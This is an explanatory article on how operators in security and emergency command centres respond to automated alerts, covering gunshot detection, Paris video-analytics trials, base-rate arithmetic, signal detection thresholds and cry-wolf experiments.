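# How operators in real-time command centres act on automated security alerts

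## What happens between an automated alert and an action?

A command centre is a room where people watch live information and direct a response. Police forces, railways, ambulance services, companies and armies run them. For a long time, staff found trouble by watching screens and answering telephones. Software now does part of this work by examining camera images, sounds, network traffic or radar returns. When it finds something that resembles an event it is meant to detect, it sends an alert, a message that something needing attention may be happening. The operator is the person who receives the alert and can dismiss it, check it, pass it on or act on it.

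### Where alerts arrive

Video rooms have the clearest reason to want such software because they have far more cameras than staff can watch. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, has more than 14,000 cameras, and the railway company SNCF has 11,000 in Paris-region stations alone. Around the 2024 Olympic Games, a temporary French law let both companies, the Paris police and the city of Cannes run image-analysis software on some of their cameras. Vie publique, a French public-information site, hosts the official evaluation. A decree allowed the software to detect eight kinds of event, including an abandoned object, a person on the ground, an overcrowded space and someone entering a closed area. An SNCF operator received a short notice with the camera, date, time and type of event.

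Most reports to emergency dispatch still come by telephone. A call-taker questions the caller and chooses an incident type, and a dispatcher sends a unit. The automated parts are gunshot detectors, which send a location without a caller, and call-handling software, which sorts calls. *Improving 9-1-1 Operations with Artificial Intelligence*, from the US federal telecommunications agency NTIA, describes using AI to triage calls during surges, when they would otherwise all wait in the same queue regardless of urgency.

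Analysts in a cyber security operations centre watch an organisation's computers and networks. Each alert, such as a login from an unusual place, is typically one entry in a long list, with a severity rating beside it. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) describes a design in which software handles more of that list by itself as the operator's load rises. Air-defence crews often have the least time to act. Their alert is a radar symbol that software has labelled friendly or hostile, sometimes with a proposal to fire.

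### One gunshot alert in New York

ShotSpotter is a network of street microphones that SoundThinking sells to cities. The NYPD's use policy, *ShotSpotter* (2026), describes how an alert gets from microphone to patrol car. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* traces the same route through the records.

When at least three microphones pick up a sound like a gunshot, the system sends the vendor's review centre the time, the location and a clip of the sound with one second of audio on either side. If only two microphones pick up a shot, the process ends without a person reviewing it. The sensors keep 24 hours of audio, but the vendor's staff can search it only when somebody presents evidence of a missed shot.

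Software then classifies each sound as gunfire or something else and attaches a confidence rating, according to the Associated Press' *ShotSpotter Document Reveals Key Human Role in Gunshot Tech*. In any such system, the threshold is the score above which the software sends an alert, so whoever sets it prevents many alerts in advance. In the French trials, technicians did this separately for each camera, drawing a zone on the image and setting, for example, how many people in it counted as a crowd.

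An alert may not show how confident the software was, because a score just over the threshold and a score near certainty can produce the same message. SNCF's software outlined people and objects in the video to reach its result, then deleted the outlined version at once, so the operator had to work out from the plain picture what had triggered the alert. ShotSpotter's reviewers could see whether the algorithm had high confidence until June 2022, when the company removed the rating because, it said, other elements correlated more closely with accurate human assessment. Removing the rating has some merit because it prevents reviewers from relying on it too heavily, but they also can't tell which cases the software scored as borderline.

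The alert waits in a queue until someone is free. A sound clip can be played later, but a live camera picture keeps changing, so a person who climbed a fence may have left the frame before anyone looks. RATP kept 24 hours of recordings so that its staff could go back and check.

At the vendor's review centre, an employee listens to the clip, looks at the waveform and confirms or changes the software's classification. The company designed this check to take less than 60 seconds. According to the New York City Comptroller, most detections are classified as non-gunfire at this step and go no further. The company said in 2021 that reviewers overrule the algorithm about 10% of the time. A reviewer who is unsure must either report the sound as certain or send nothing. The Associated Press obtained a confidential operations document recording a request from the New York police that the vendor stop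 labelling sounds "probable gunfire" and publish only definite classifications.

A published alert appears on a screen in the police department's Operations unit. Somebody there notifies the Communications Section, whose staff type the incident into the dispatch system, and a radio dispatcher assigns a patrol car. On paper, police staff handle the alert three times before a car moves, but in June 2023 officers went out on all 940 alerts the department received. By contrast, call-takers in Fairfax, Virginia, settle nearly half of all calls from people without sending police, according to a study cited in *How 911 callers and call-takers impact police encounters with the public* (Gillooly, 2020).

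At RATP, staff in a separate room checked each alert first, comparing the view from neighbouring cameras. If the event still seemed possible, they called the security post, which decided whether to intervene. RATP chose the separate room because the security post had little space for extra screens, but it meant that two groups of staff had to find an alert credible before anyone intervened.

The field unit acts last and knows only what the earlier steps passed on. Gillooly, who has worked as a 911 call-taker, explains that the incident type affects how many cars go, how fast they drive and what the officers expect to find. Call-takers pick the type from a fixed menu, which gives each entry a priority but has no way to record a caller's hesitation.

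Officers confirmed 122 of the 940 alerts in June 2023 as shootings, judged 47 unfounded, and could not determine whether the other 771 were real. Some of those 771 may have been shootings, since a gunman can leave no evidence behind. Nobody knows how many, because the department does not track whether later evidence confirms that a shot was fired.

### Right and wrong alerts

Any case that the software examines has one of four outcomes. For an abandoned bag in a station they are these:

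| | The software sends an alert | The software sends nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody has abandoned a bag | True alert | Miss |
| Nobody has abandoned a bag | False alert | Correct silence |

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) applies signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, to people working with alert systems. The theory separates a detector's sensitivity, which is how well it distinguishes real events from background noise, from its threshold, which is the level at which it sends an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more real events but also produces more false alerts, and raising it does the reverse. Only better sensitivity can reduce missed events and false alerts together. The best threshold depends on the sensitivity, how often the event occurs and how serious each kind of error is. When the event is rare, even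 an accurate detector can send mostly false alerts, as the arithmetic in the next section shows.

Misses are harder to count than false alerts, which leave a record. Vie publique points out that people would have to watch all the video and compare what they found with what the software found, which the French services rarely did. A partial count is possible when events leave other records. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *ShotSpotter Evaluation* (2024) examined the 52 known shootings in which somebody was wounded or killed in the pilot area of Durham, North Carolina. ShotSpotter published alerts for 26 of them, while people called 911 about 50. The evaluation attributes eight of the misses to system failure or human error.

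A shooting can therefore be missed at several points in the chain. New York's contract with the vendor distinguishes "missed incidents", which are shootings the system never detected, from "false negatives", which are shootings it detected but the software or a reviewer then dismissed. Manhattan had 25 missed incidents, 5 false negatives and 105 published alerts in February 2022. The contract measures performance as published alerts divided by the sum of all three numbers, which gives 105/135, or 78%. Oddly, a published false alert raises this score, because it adds one to both the numerator and the denominator.

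### How operators respond

Operators respond to a system's silence as well as to its alerts. Joachim Meyer's experiments in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001) suggested that these responses involve two separate kinds of trust, compliance and reliance. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004) built this distinction into a wider framework. Compliance is acting as an alert directs when it sounds, and reliance is assuming that all is well when no alert sounds. A guard who has stopped getting up for a door alarm may still take its silence as proof that the door is shut. That guard has low compliance and high reliance, and needs a different remedy from a colleague who responds to every alarm.

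An operator is calibrated when their trust in each kind of message matches how often that kind is right. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes a way to measure calibration. Operators have a cutoff, the amount of evidence they require before they treat a case as real. An alert should lower that cutoff and silence should raise it, and a researcher can calculate by how much from the detector's accuracy. The difference between the calculated and observed shifts shows how far the operator over-trusts or under-trusts the system.

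Operators can rely on alerts too little or too much. The cry-wolf effect is when operators respond to alerts more slowly or less often after many false ones. Automation bias is when operators give an automated cue more weight than its reliability justifies, and so overlook or overrule contrary evidence. They may act on a wrong alert although the picture on the screen contradicts it, or fail to act on a real event in plain view because no alert came. Later sections cover the experiments on each. Both problems can occur in the same room. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* begins with tired operators who ignore a display that gives too many false alerts, and warns that the proposed remedy, letting software handle more alerts by itself, can train the same operators to approve its decisions without checking them.

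Little research has been done inside security rooms. *Designing the Interaction With Intelligent Decision Support Systems in Control Rooms* (Mancuso, Tancredi and Presta, 2025) identifies 25 recent studies that dealt in any depth with operators' trust, their awareness of the situation or the explanations they receive. Four of these studies covered electric power, four covered nuclear plants and one covered video surveillance.

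### Who decides

Some alerts only direct an operator's attention. Under the French law, the software could only signal a listed event, and no decision about an individual could be based on that signal alone. When the software signalled that someone was in a closed railway tunnel, an SNCF operator saw the person on the live video and called the railway's security staff. The official report of the offence names the operator and doesn't mention the software, because a human was considered to have made the detection.

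Other alerts recommend an action, such as sending a unit or engaging a target, and an operator can accept the recommendation without judging the case independently. Whether an alert works as a report or a recommendation depends as much on local practice as on its wording. A ShotSpotter alert, for example, formally reports a sound, but it works as an instruction in a department that sends a car to every alert.

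Operators' powers also differ: some systems act only after an operator approves, while others act unless the operator stops them. Air-defence crews work with both arrangements. The difference matters most when time runs out, because a distracted operator lets a real threat pass under the first arrangement and a mistaken shot go ahead under the second. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when its risks require it. They add that people must be able to recognise when intervention is necessary and have the control to carry it out. They warn that without this control, an organisation makes people responsible for harm they cannot prevent.

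Real-time oversight corrects single outputs, while systemic oversight changes the system that produces them. SNCF's video operators had only real-time oversight, because the company kept them out of the vendor's software to limit security risks. If a shadow kept triggering alerts on one camera, an operator could dismiss each alert but could not redraw the detection zone. RATP kept a logbook at the workstation for such faults and passed them to the vendor when the vendor next adjusted the settings.

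In all of these arrangements, a person checks the software's alerts for errors, starting from material that the software selected. ShotSpotter's reviewers listen to a clip that the system extracted. SNCF's operators start from the camera identified in the alert, though they can open any of the other 11,000 to look from another angle. A reviewer with less than a minute and a single recording has little time to verify an alert and little independent evidence to check it against. Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice scientist, told the Associated Press that he did not know whether ShotSpotter's software and reviewer together would outperform the software alone, and that the company should run the validation to find out.

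## Why are most alerts false even when the detector is accurate?

Most alerts are false because the events the detector looks for are rare. Cameras film millions of ordinary minutes for every assault or abandoned bomb, so even a tiny error rate on those minutes produces more alerts than the real events do.

### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that software examines 1,000,000 short video clips a day and that 10 of them show a real incident, a base rate of 0.001%. The software sends an alert for 95% of real incidents (its hit rate) and for 0.1% of clips in which nothing has happened (its false-alert rate). On an average day, it sends 9.5 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. The share of alerts that are true, called the positive predictive value, is therefore 9.5/1,009.5, or 0.94%.

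Bayes' rule puts this calculation in general form. If H is the hit rate, F the false-alert rate and p the base rate, then

positive predictive value = (H × p) / (H × p + F × (1 − p))

The top line is the share of all clips that produce a true alert, and the bottom line adds the share that produce a false one. A better hit rate hardly changes the result, because even software that caught all 10 incidents would be right in only 0.99% of its alerts. Cutting the false-alert rate tenfold helps more, but only about 9% of alerts (9.5 out of 109.5) would be true. For half of the alerts to be true, the false-alert rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

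Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, derived a similar requirement for computer networks. He assumed a small office whose machines write 1,000,000 log records a day, with two intrusions that each leave traces in ten records. Even if the software caught every intrusion, it could flag only one in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alerts were to be true. If it flagged one in 1,000, about 2% of its alerts would be true. The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring how common something is when making such estimates. Axelsson illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of having the disease.

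The same arithmetic means that operators can almost always rely on the absence of an alert. In the video example, only about one in two million clips without an alert contains an incident, although the software still misses one incident every two days.

A detector's accuracy percentage doesn't show how many of its alerts are false. The software in the example classifies 99.9% of clips correctly, but a program that never sent an alert would get 99.999% right. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, calls accuracy irrelevant for this purpose because it gives correctly staying silent as much weight as detecting an attack. Erbacher also found that researchers use "false alarm rate" for several different quantities. Some mean the share of harmless cases that trigger an alert, which is 0.1% in the example, while others mean the share of alerts that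 are false, which is 99.1%. A buyer needs to ask which one a vendor's figure refers to.

Test results can mislead in the same way. Erbacher mentions a test set in which 40% of the cases were positive. On data like that, the software in the example would have a positive predictive value of 99.8%, even though its hit rate and false-alert rate would be unchanged.

### Sensitivity and threshold

Detection software typically gives each case a score. Real events tend to score higher than ordinary ones, but the scores overlap. On camera, for example, a thief running from a shop can look much like a commuter running for a train. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, illustrate the overlap with eye pressure, which doctors use as evidence of glaucoma. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so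 a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. A threshold of 30 misses some diseased eyes and flags some healthy ones, and no other threshold avoids both errors. Scurich (2022), who studied threat assessment for homeland security, says the scores of dangerous and harmless people will overlap however accurate the algorithm is.

Signal detection theory measures a detector's sensitivity by how far apart the two sets of scores lie. The measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average score of real events and the average score of non-events, in standard deviations. If both sets follow a bell curve of the same width, then

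d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where z converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve. A hit rate of 95% corresponds to 1.64 and a false-alert rate of 0.1% to −3.09, so the software in the example has a d′ of about 4.7. Moving the threshold changes both rates but not d′. A graph of the hit rate against the false-alert rate at every possible threshold is called the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve. Four points on the curve for this software are:

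| False-alert rate | Hit rate | True alerts a day | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 9.9 | 10,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 9.5 | 1,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 85% | 8.5 | 100 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 68% | 6.8 | 10 | 40% |

A technician who raises the threshold until the false-alert rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% misses one more real incident a day. Making the same cut while keeping the hit rate at 95% would take a better detector, with a d′ of about 5.4.

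The table depends on the bell-curve assumption, which matters most at the extremes, where a few unusual scenes can produce many high scores. The theory also usually assumes that every case either is an event or isn't. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) set out to relax this second assumption in *Fuzzy signal detection theory*. It fits a person on a railway track better than a crowded platform, where someone must first decide how many people count as a crowd.

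### The best threshold

Signal detection theory gives a formula for choosing between the rows of the table. It expresses a threshold as a ratio, β. A β of 30 means that the software sends an alert only when the score is at least 30 times as likely to come from a real event as from a non-event. The best value is

β* = ((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alert / cost of a miss)

Here, the harm of a false alert is how much worse it is than correctly raising no alert, and the harm of a missed threat is how much worse it is than a true alert.

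In the video example, the first factor is about 100,000. If the two errors are equally bad, the software should send an alert only when the evidence is at least 100,000 times as likely to come from an incident as from an ordinary scene. It would then send about one false alert a day but catch fewer than half of the incidents. Few police forces would accept that, because they fear a missed stabbing far more than an unnecessary look at a screen. If a miss is about 3,300 times as bad as a false alert, β* falls to about 30, which is the example's original threshold. If it is 120,000 times as bad, the best choice is the top row of the table, with 10,000 false alerts a day.

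A centre can set its threshold correctly and still receive mostly false alerts. Under the formula, an alert is worth sending whenever the probability of a real event exceeds the cost of a false alert divided by the combined cost of a false alert and a missed event. If a missed event costs 3,300 times as much as a false alert, that threshold is a 1 in 3,301 chance that the alert is true.

Fear of a miss favours a low alert threshold, but a low threshold produces many false alerts when the event is rare. Swets and colleagues describe this problem in inspections for cracks in aircraft wings. A missed crack can kill a planeload of passengers, while a false alert only grounds an aircraft, so a low threshold seems justified. But cracks are so rare that even a moderate or strict threshold tends to produce too many false alerts to handle.

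A threshold that suits one place can also be badly wrong in another. Swets and colleagues describe HIV blood tests whose manufacturers had set the thresholds for screening donated blood. Clinics then used the tests on groups with infection rates from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. With the weight given to each kind of error held constant, the best threshold (β) ranged from about 3,000 for the lowest-risk group to about 1 for the highest. Camera software needs a similar adjustment when it is moved from a quiet depot to a street full of bars.

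People who choose thresholds themselves find this hard. In *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, Botzer, Meyer and colleagues asked participants to set the threshold of a warning light in a simulated factory. The first of the two experiments included 72 engineering students. Everyone knew how often products were faulty and what each error cost. Some also saw the light's hit and false-alert rates, and others saw its predictive values, meaning how likely a fault was when the light did or did not indicate one. Every group's thresholds differed from the best one, but the group that saw the predictive values came closest. A manager choosing between the rows of the table would probably do better using its last column than its first two.

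### Alerts as workload

The harm from a false alert is the hardest to estimate, because it depends on what else the operator has to do. The software in the example sends about 1,010 alerts a day, or 42 an hour. If each takes 30 seconds to check, they take up 21 minutes of every hour, or 35% of one operator's time. That is manageable for an operator whose radio and telephone work takes up less than the other 65%.

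Alerts don't arrive evenly, however. If they come at random and each takes the same time to check, standard queueing theory gives the average wait before an operator starts on one:

average wait = checking time × u / (2 × (1 − u))

where u is the share of the operator's time that alerts fill. At 35%, the average wait is 8 seconds. If the rate doubles, it rises to 35 seconds, and at 95% it is nearly five minutes. A threefold burst brings 126 alerts an hour, which need 63 minutes of work, so the queue grows for as long as the burst lasts. Rain on the lenses could easily do worse. After an hour at ten times the usual rate, 300 alerts would be waiting, and a new one would wait two and a half hours unless somebody moved it forward.

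Thirty seconds is also optimistic for some kinds of work. Erbacher assumes that a cyber security analyst handles 12 alerts an hour, so the example's 42 would occupy three and a half people. He also considers a network that receives 2.5 terabytes a day, which is about 120 million packets (the small units in which networks carry data) an hour. If 0.37% of packets raised false alerts, there would be about 442,000 false alerts an hour, and each shift would need about 37,000 analysts. No centre works like that, and Erbacher offers the figure only to show the scale of the problem. Software that judges whole sessions instead of single packets makes fewer judgements, so it has fewer chances to be wrong.

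Merging repeated alerts is another way to shrink the list. In a survey of large companies that Erbacher cites, 37% of the security executives said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month, and 64% of those alerts were redundant. Some researchers argue that analysts can dismiss most false alerts at a glance, but Erbacher objects that nobody validates this claim. The claim matters a great deal to the calculation because halving the average checking time doubles the number of alerts one person can handle.

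### Software and operator together

*Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analyses the software and the operator as one detection system. Designers usually choose the threshold at which the software best balances hits and false alerts. Sorkin and Woods showed that this threshold does not give the best performance for the software and operator together, and that adjusting it to the operator's workload can greatly improve their combined performance.

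In the video example, lowering the threshold to the value in the top row of the table raises the number of incidents the software detects from 9.5 to 9.9 a day. It also raises the number of alerts to about 417 an hour, of which one operator can check 120. An operator who checks them in no particular order will see about 29% of them, and so fewer than three of the day's ten incidents. As a result, the centre catches over six fewer incidents a day than it did at the higher threshold.

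Workload is a reason to raise the alert threshold, but having an operator check each alert can be a reason to lower it. If the software sent patrol cars by itself, each false alert would cause a wasted journey. When an operator checks first, many false alerts take up only half a minute. There is more reason to keep the threshold high where an alert goes straight to the person who must react, such as a driver, because no colleague filters out the errors. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) examined such warnings in cars and noted that radars had become cheap and reliable, but that practical constraints still made perfect detection difficult.

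Even a careful check cannot fully make up for a very low base rate. Suppose the operator in the example confirms 95% of true alerts and wrongly accepts only 5% of false ones. About 9 true and 50 false alerts get through each day, so 85% of the alerts the operator accepts are still false. Swets and colleagues report a similar result for HIV tests among a company's employees, about 0.3% of whom were infected. Of the people who tested positive on both a screening test and a more conclusive second test, six out of seven did not have the virus. Demanding still more evidence reduces false alerts further. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) calculates that false flags fall very quickly when a surveillance system requires more matches before it flags a person, but the system also misses more of its real targets.

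Later work has put numbers on how much two detectors can gain from each other. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, calculated the best possible sensitivity of an operator who receives yes-or-no alerts. It is approximately

d′ of the pair = √(d′H² + d′A² − 0.3 × d′H × d′A)

where d′H is the operator's sensitivity and d′A the software's. If each has a d′ of 1, the pair can reach about 1.3. In terms of errors, that is an improvement from 69% hits with 31% false alerts to 74% hits with 26%. If the software has a d′ of 2 and the operator 1, the pair reaches only 2.06, so the operator adds almost nothing. Part of the problem is that a yes-or-no alert discards the score. Two equal detectors that shared all their information could reach 1.41, which is an argument for showing operators how confident the software was.

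These are upper limits because they depend on the operator and the software making independent errors. A reviewer who hears the same sound clip as the software may well be fooled by the same firework. RATP's staff, who looked at neighbouring cameras, had a better chance of catching a mistake. The limits also depend on the operator trusting the detector as much as its accuracy warrants. Meyer and Kuchar calculate that an operator who trusts a poor detector too much can do worse than an operator working alone, and that one who trusts a good detector too little can do worse than the software alone.

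In laboratory tests, people usually err by trusting good software too little. *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection* gave people aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved their decisions, but people came closest to making full use of the 60% aid, which deserved little weight. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) found the same pattern among 127 participants, who fell furthest short of the best possible performance when the aid was most reliable and when the task was hardest.

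Meyer and Kuchar leave workload out of their calculation, but they note that an aid with low sensitivity can still be worthwhile if it saves the operator effort. In a command centre with thousands of cameras, saving effort probably matters more than the other considerations. They compare the aid with an operator who examines every case unaided, but nobody is watching most of those cameras, so no one would look at an incident on one of them without an alert.

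## What do operators do when most alerts are false?

Few people ignore every alert from a system that is usually wrong. In experiments, some participants respond to only some of the alerts, others respond slowly, and many check each alert if they can. Their choice depends on how many alerts are true, how busy they are and, most of all, whether they can check other evidence before deciding.

### The first cry-wolf experiments

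Early research on false alarms dealt with people who were in danger themselves. The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz, whose book on the subject appeared in 1984, threatened participants with an electric shock and announced it in three stages. They had three minutes to protect themselves, and most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began. Breznitz wanted to separate the effects of false alarms on fear and on protective action, and thought the timing of the decision might explain how the two were related.

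Later experiments replaced the shock with a second task, which is closer to work in a command centre. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 undergraduates a demanding computer task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern psychologists call probability matching. When 25% of the alarms were true, for example, these students answered about a quarter of them. The other 10% or so answered either all of the alarms or none.

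Matching, or answering the same share of alerts as are true, is a poor strategy for someone who cannot tell true alerts from false ones. If 25% are true, a person who ignores them all is right 75% of the time, but a person who answers a random quarter of them is right only 62.5% of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75). Weighting the two kinds of error differently does not make matching the best strategy, because answering every alert is best if a miss is more than three times as bad as answering a false alert, and answering none is best if it is less than three times as bad.

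The students may not have been choosing at random, however. In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect*, a dissertation on the same 138 students, Bliss (1993) reports that the urgency of an alarm and the difficulty of the main task both modestly affected response rates. A student who answered urgent alarms and skipped others when the main task was hard could have had the same overall response rate as one who guessed.

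In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) measured how quickly participants reacted to warnings. Bonuses and penalties rewarded fast reactions and accuracy on a tracking task. Participants reacted quickly when most warnings were true and usually slowly when few were. At intermediate rates, reaction times split into a fast cluster and a slow one. Most reactions were still fast when only 39% of the warnings were true, but most were slow at 25%. Getty and colleagues judged these strategies close to the best possible for the payments on offer, so responding slowly to a doubtful warning can be sensible.

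### When operators can check an alert

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested whether the cry-wolf effect persists when people can check the alerts. They ran four experiments with 256 students in a simulated control room at a chemical plant. An alarm system inspected about six containers a minute, and participants had five seconds to send each one for rework or let it pass, while also doing mental arithmetic to order supplies. In every condition, the system flagged 80% of faulty containers and 40% of sound ones. The researchers varied only how often the containers were faulty, which changed the share of true alerts from 10% to 90%. Before the test, every participant practised on 100 containers and then saw the system's record.

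| Experiment | Students | Means of checking | Main response when 10% of alerts were true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 | None | Ignored the alert |
| 2 | 80 | A check of about 8 seconds | Checked it |
| 3 | 60 | A check of about 14 seconds | Checked it |
| 4 | 60 | As in experiment 2, with an extra task to do | Ignored it |

In the first experiment, 35 students worked with alerts of which half or fewer were true. Sixteen ignored more than 90% of the alerts, 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered practically all. The apparent, almost perfect matching in the group averages came largely from combining people who ignored nearly everything with people who answered many alerts. An average response rate is therefore weak evidence of how any one operator responds.

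Ignoring alerts was also the best policy for most of these students. The experiment penalised both kinds of error equally, so when fewer than half the alerts were true, nobody could do better than to ignore them all. Ignoring them left more time for the arithmetic too.

The option to check alerts almost eliminated the effect. In the second experiment, nobody in the groups with 10% or 30% true alerts ignored more than 90% of them, and only two people ignored more than half by the second round. Participants made the right decision on 98% of alerts when 10% were true but on only 87% when 90% were true, because many people in the 90% group trusted the alerts and skipped the check. Participants accepted a 10% risk of a needless rework but not a 10% risk of letting a faulty container through, although the penalty for both errors was the same.

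Participants probably checked too much, judging by the experiment's scoring. When 10% of alerts were true, checking prevented about three or four wrong decisions per round of 100 containers compared with ignoring every alert, a gain of about 13 points. But participants in the groups where half or most alerts were false completed about 14 fewer supply orders per round than their counterparts in the first experiment, a loss of about 21 points. The same caution may well be worthwhile in a command centre, where a miss can be far worse than a false alert.

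Making the check longer changed little, but adding another task partly restored the cry-wolf effect. Of the 12 people who had the extra task and whose alerts were true 10% of the time, three ignored more than 90% of the alerts. With the extra task, people whose alerts were true 30% of the time still checked more often than they did anything else.

These checks always gave the right answer, but checking a second camera may not. Where no check is possible and a miss would have very serious consequences, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring operators to respond to every alert, just as pilots must follow their collision-avoidance system's commands to climb or descend. The New York police similarly send officers to every gunshot alert. This stops dispatchers from ignoring alerts, but officers may still respond less urgently after many unconfirmed shootings.

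### Why false alerts can do more damage than misses

If compliance and reliance are as separate as Meyer's work suggests, false alerts should reduce only compliance, and misses should reduce only reliance.

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each steered a cursor with a joystick while using mental arithmetic to check whether a gauge's reading was safe. One group had no aid, and another had an aid that was always right. The remaining students had one of two aids that were each right in 48 of 80 trials. One caught all 40 gauge failures but sent 32 false alerts, while the other sent no false alerts but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

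Students whose aid missed failures still trusted its alerts. They responded to a true alert in 0.37 seconds, about as fast as students with the perfect aid (0.41 seconds). Students whose aid sent false alerts took 1.69 seconds, longer than students without an aid took in comparable trials (0.91 seconds). The students who got false alerts were apparently rereading the gauge each time, but they still accepted about a third of the false alerts.

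The false alerts also reduced reliance. The aid that gave them never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until an alert sounded. But even before any alert, they steered worse than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Misses, in contrast, reduced only reliance.

Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. Operators notice a false alert at once but may never notice a miss, so false alerts may lower their opinion of the whole system. The noise of frequent alerts may disrupt other work. Operators may also look at the gauge in advance so that they can judge the next alert faster. The last explanation fits the experiment's design, because the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and its users could expect an alert within seconds.

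Other studies disagree about the crossover. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign that false alerts reduced reliance, but misses did. When the share of silences that were correct fell from 98% to 93%, participants with time to spare went from checking almost none of them to checking about 40%, while those with the extra task checked only about 9%. Wickens and Colcombe's *Dual-Task Performance Consequences* (2007) concludes that designers can justifiably accept more false alerts, because systems prone to misses appeared to harm performance. An alerting system with four false alerts for every miss improved both accuracy and performance on the other task.

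The experiments also gave people feedback that most operators lack. After every trial, Dixon's students saw a green or red screen showing whether they had been right. An operator watching cameras gets no such message when the software misses an assault, and so can lose confidence in the alerts while still relying too much on the software when it gives none.

### Are aids below 70% reliability worse than none?

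Automation researchers often quote a rule that an aid less than about 70% reliable is worse than no aid. The rule comes from a 2007 analysis by Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a technical note for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), explains their method. Wickens and Dixon collected 35 comparisons, from 16 studies, between people with an imperfect aid and people without one. They scored each comparison from −2 to 2, depending on whether the aid made performance significantly worse or better, and fitted a straight line to the scores. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval of 63% to 77%.

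Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using the size of each effect rather than its statistical significance, which depends heavily on how many people took part. From 34 comparisons in 12 studies, they estimated the crossing point at 65%, with a much wider interval of 39% to 72%. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much the aids helped. Only two of the 12 studies found any harm from an aid, and without them there would be no crossing point to estimate. Both came from the same research group and used similar tasks, and one was the gauge experiment by Dixon and colleagues.

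The rule is even harder to apply to rare events, because "reliability" here means accuracy over all cases. By that measure, the video software in the previous section's example is 99.9% reliable. A manager who read the rule as a minimum share of true alerts would switch off almost every detector of rare events, including useful ones. In one visual-search study that Rein and colleagues included, the aid improved performance considerably even though only 23% of its alerts were true. Across all the studies, they found no statistically reliable link between the share of true alerts and the benefit of the aid.

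The reliability percentage depends on which cases are counted. For example, FAA software predicts conflicts between aircraft up to 20 minutes ahead. Its reliability was above the whole range of plausible crossing points when Rein and colleagues counted every pair of aircraft it had correctly not flagged, and below the whole range when they excluded those pairs.

All these studies also compared the aid with a person who had the raw information and was supposed to be watching it, but most cameras in a command centre have no such person.

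### Air traffic controllers and nurses

Air traffic controllers get frequent false alerts. Their software warns them when two aircraft are about to pass too close. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of these conflict alerts were unnecessary in the US centres that handle aircraft between airports. They based the estimate on how long alerts lasted and on whether and when controllers responded. The figure was 91% for warnings that an aircraft was flying too low.

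Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined radar records of 495 conflict alerts for a cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alerts lead controllers to ignore true ones or respond to them late. Of the alerts, 45% were false, and the rate ranged from 28% to 58%. The centres with the most false alerts had more alerts without a response, but the team found no evidence that these were true alerts or that responses came later. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. The team reached the same conclusion in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, which covers 497 alerts at five facilities.

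In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues studied video from patient rooms in a children's hospital and found that nurses responded more slowly after more alarms that required no action. On regular wards, 99% of alarms required no action, according to The Hospitalist's *99% of Medical-Device Monitoring Alerts Not Actionable* (2015). Becker's Hospital Review's *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* reports a later study of 38 nurses over 551 hours of care, in which only 50 of the 11,745 alarms called for action and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes.

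The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to. About 55% of the controllers' alerts were true, and the lowest rate in the study was 42%. In the experiment by Getty and colleagues, people still responded quickly when 39% of alerts were true. Fewer than 1% of the nurses' alarms called for action, far below any rate tested in those experiments. The air traffic study therefore shows that controllers can cope with a system that is wrong nearly half the time, but it doesn't show whether they could cope with one that is almost always wrong.

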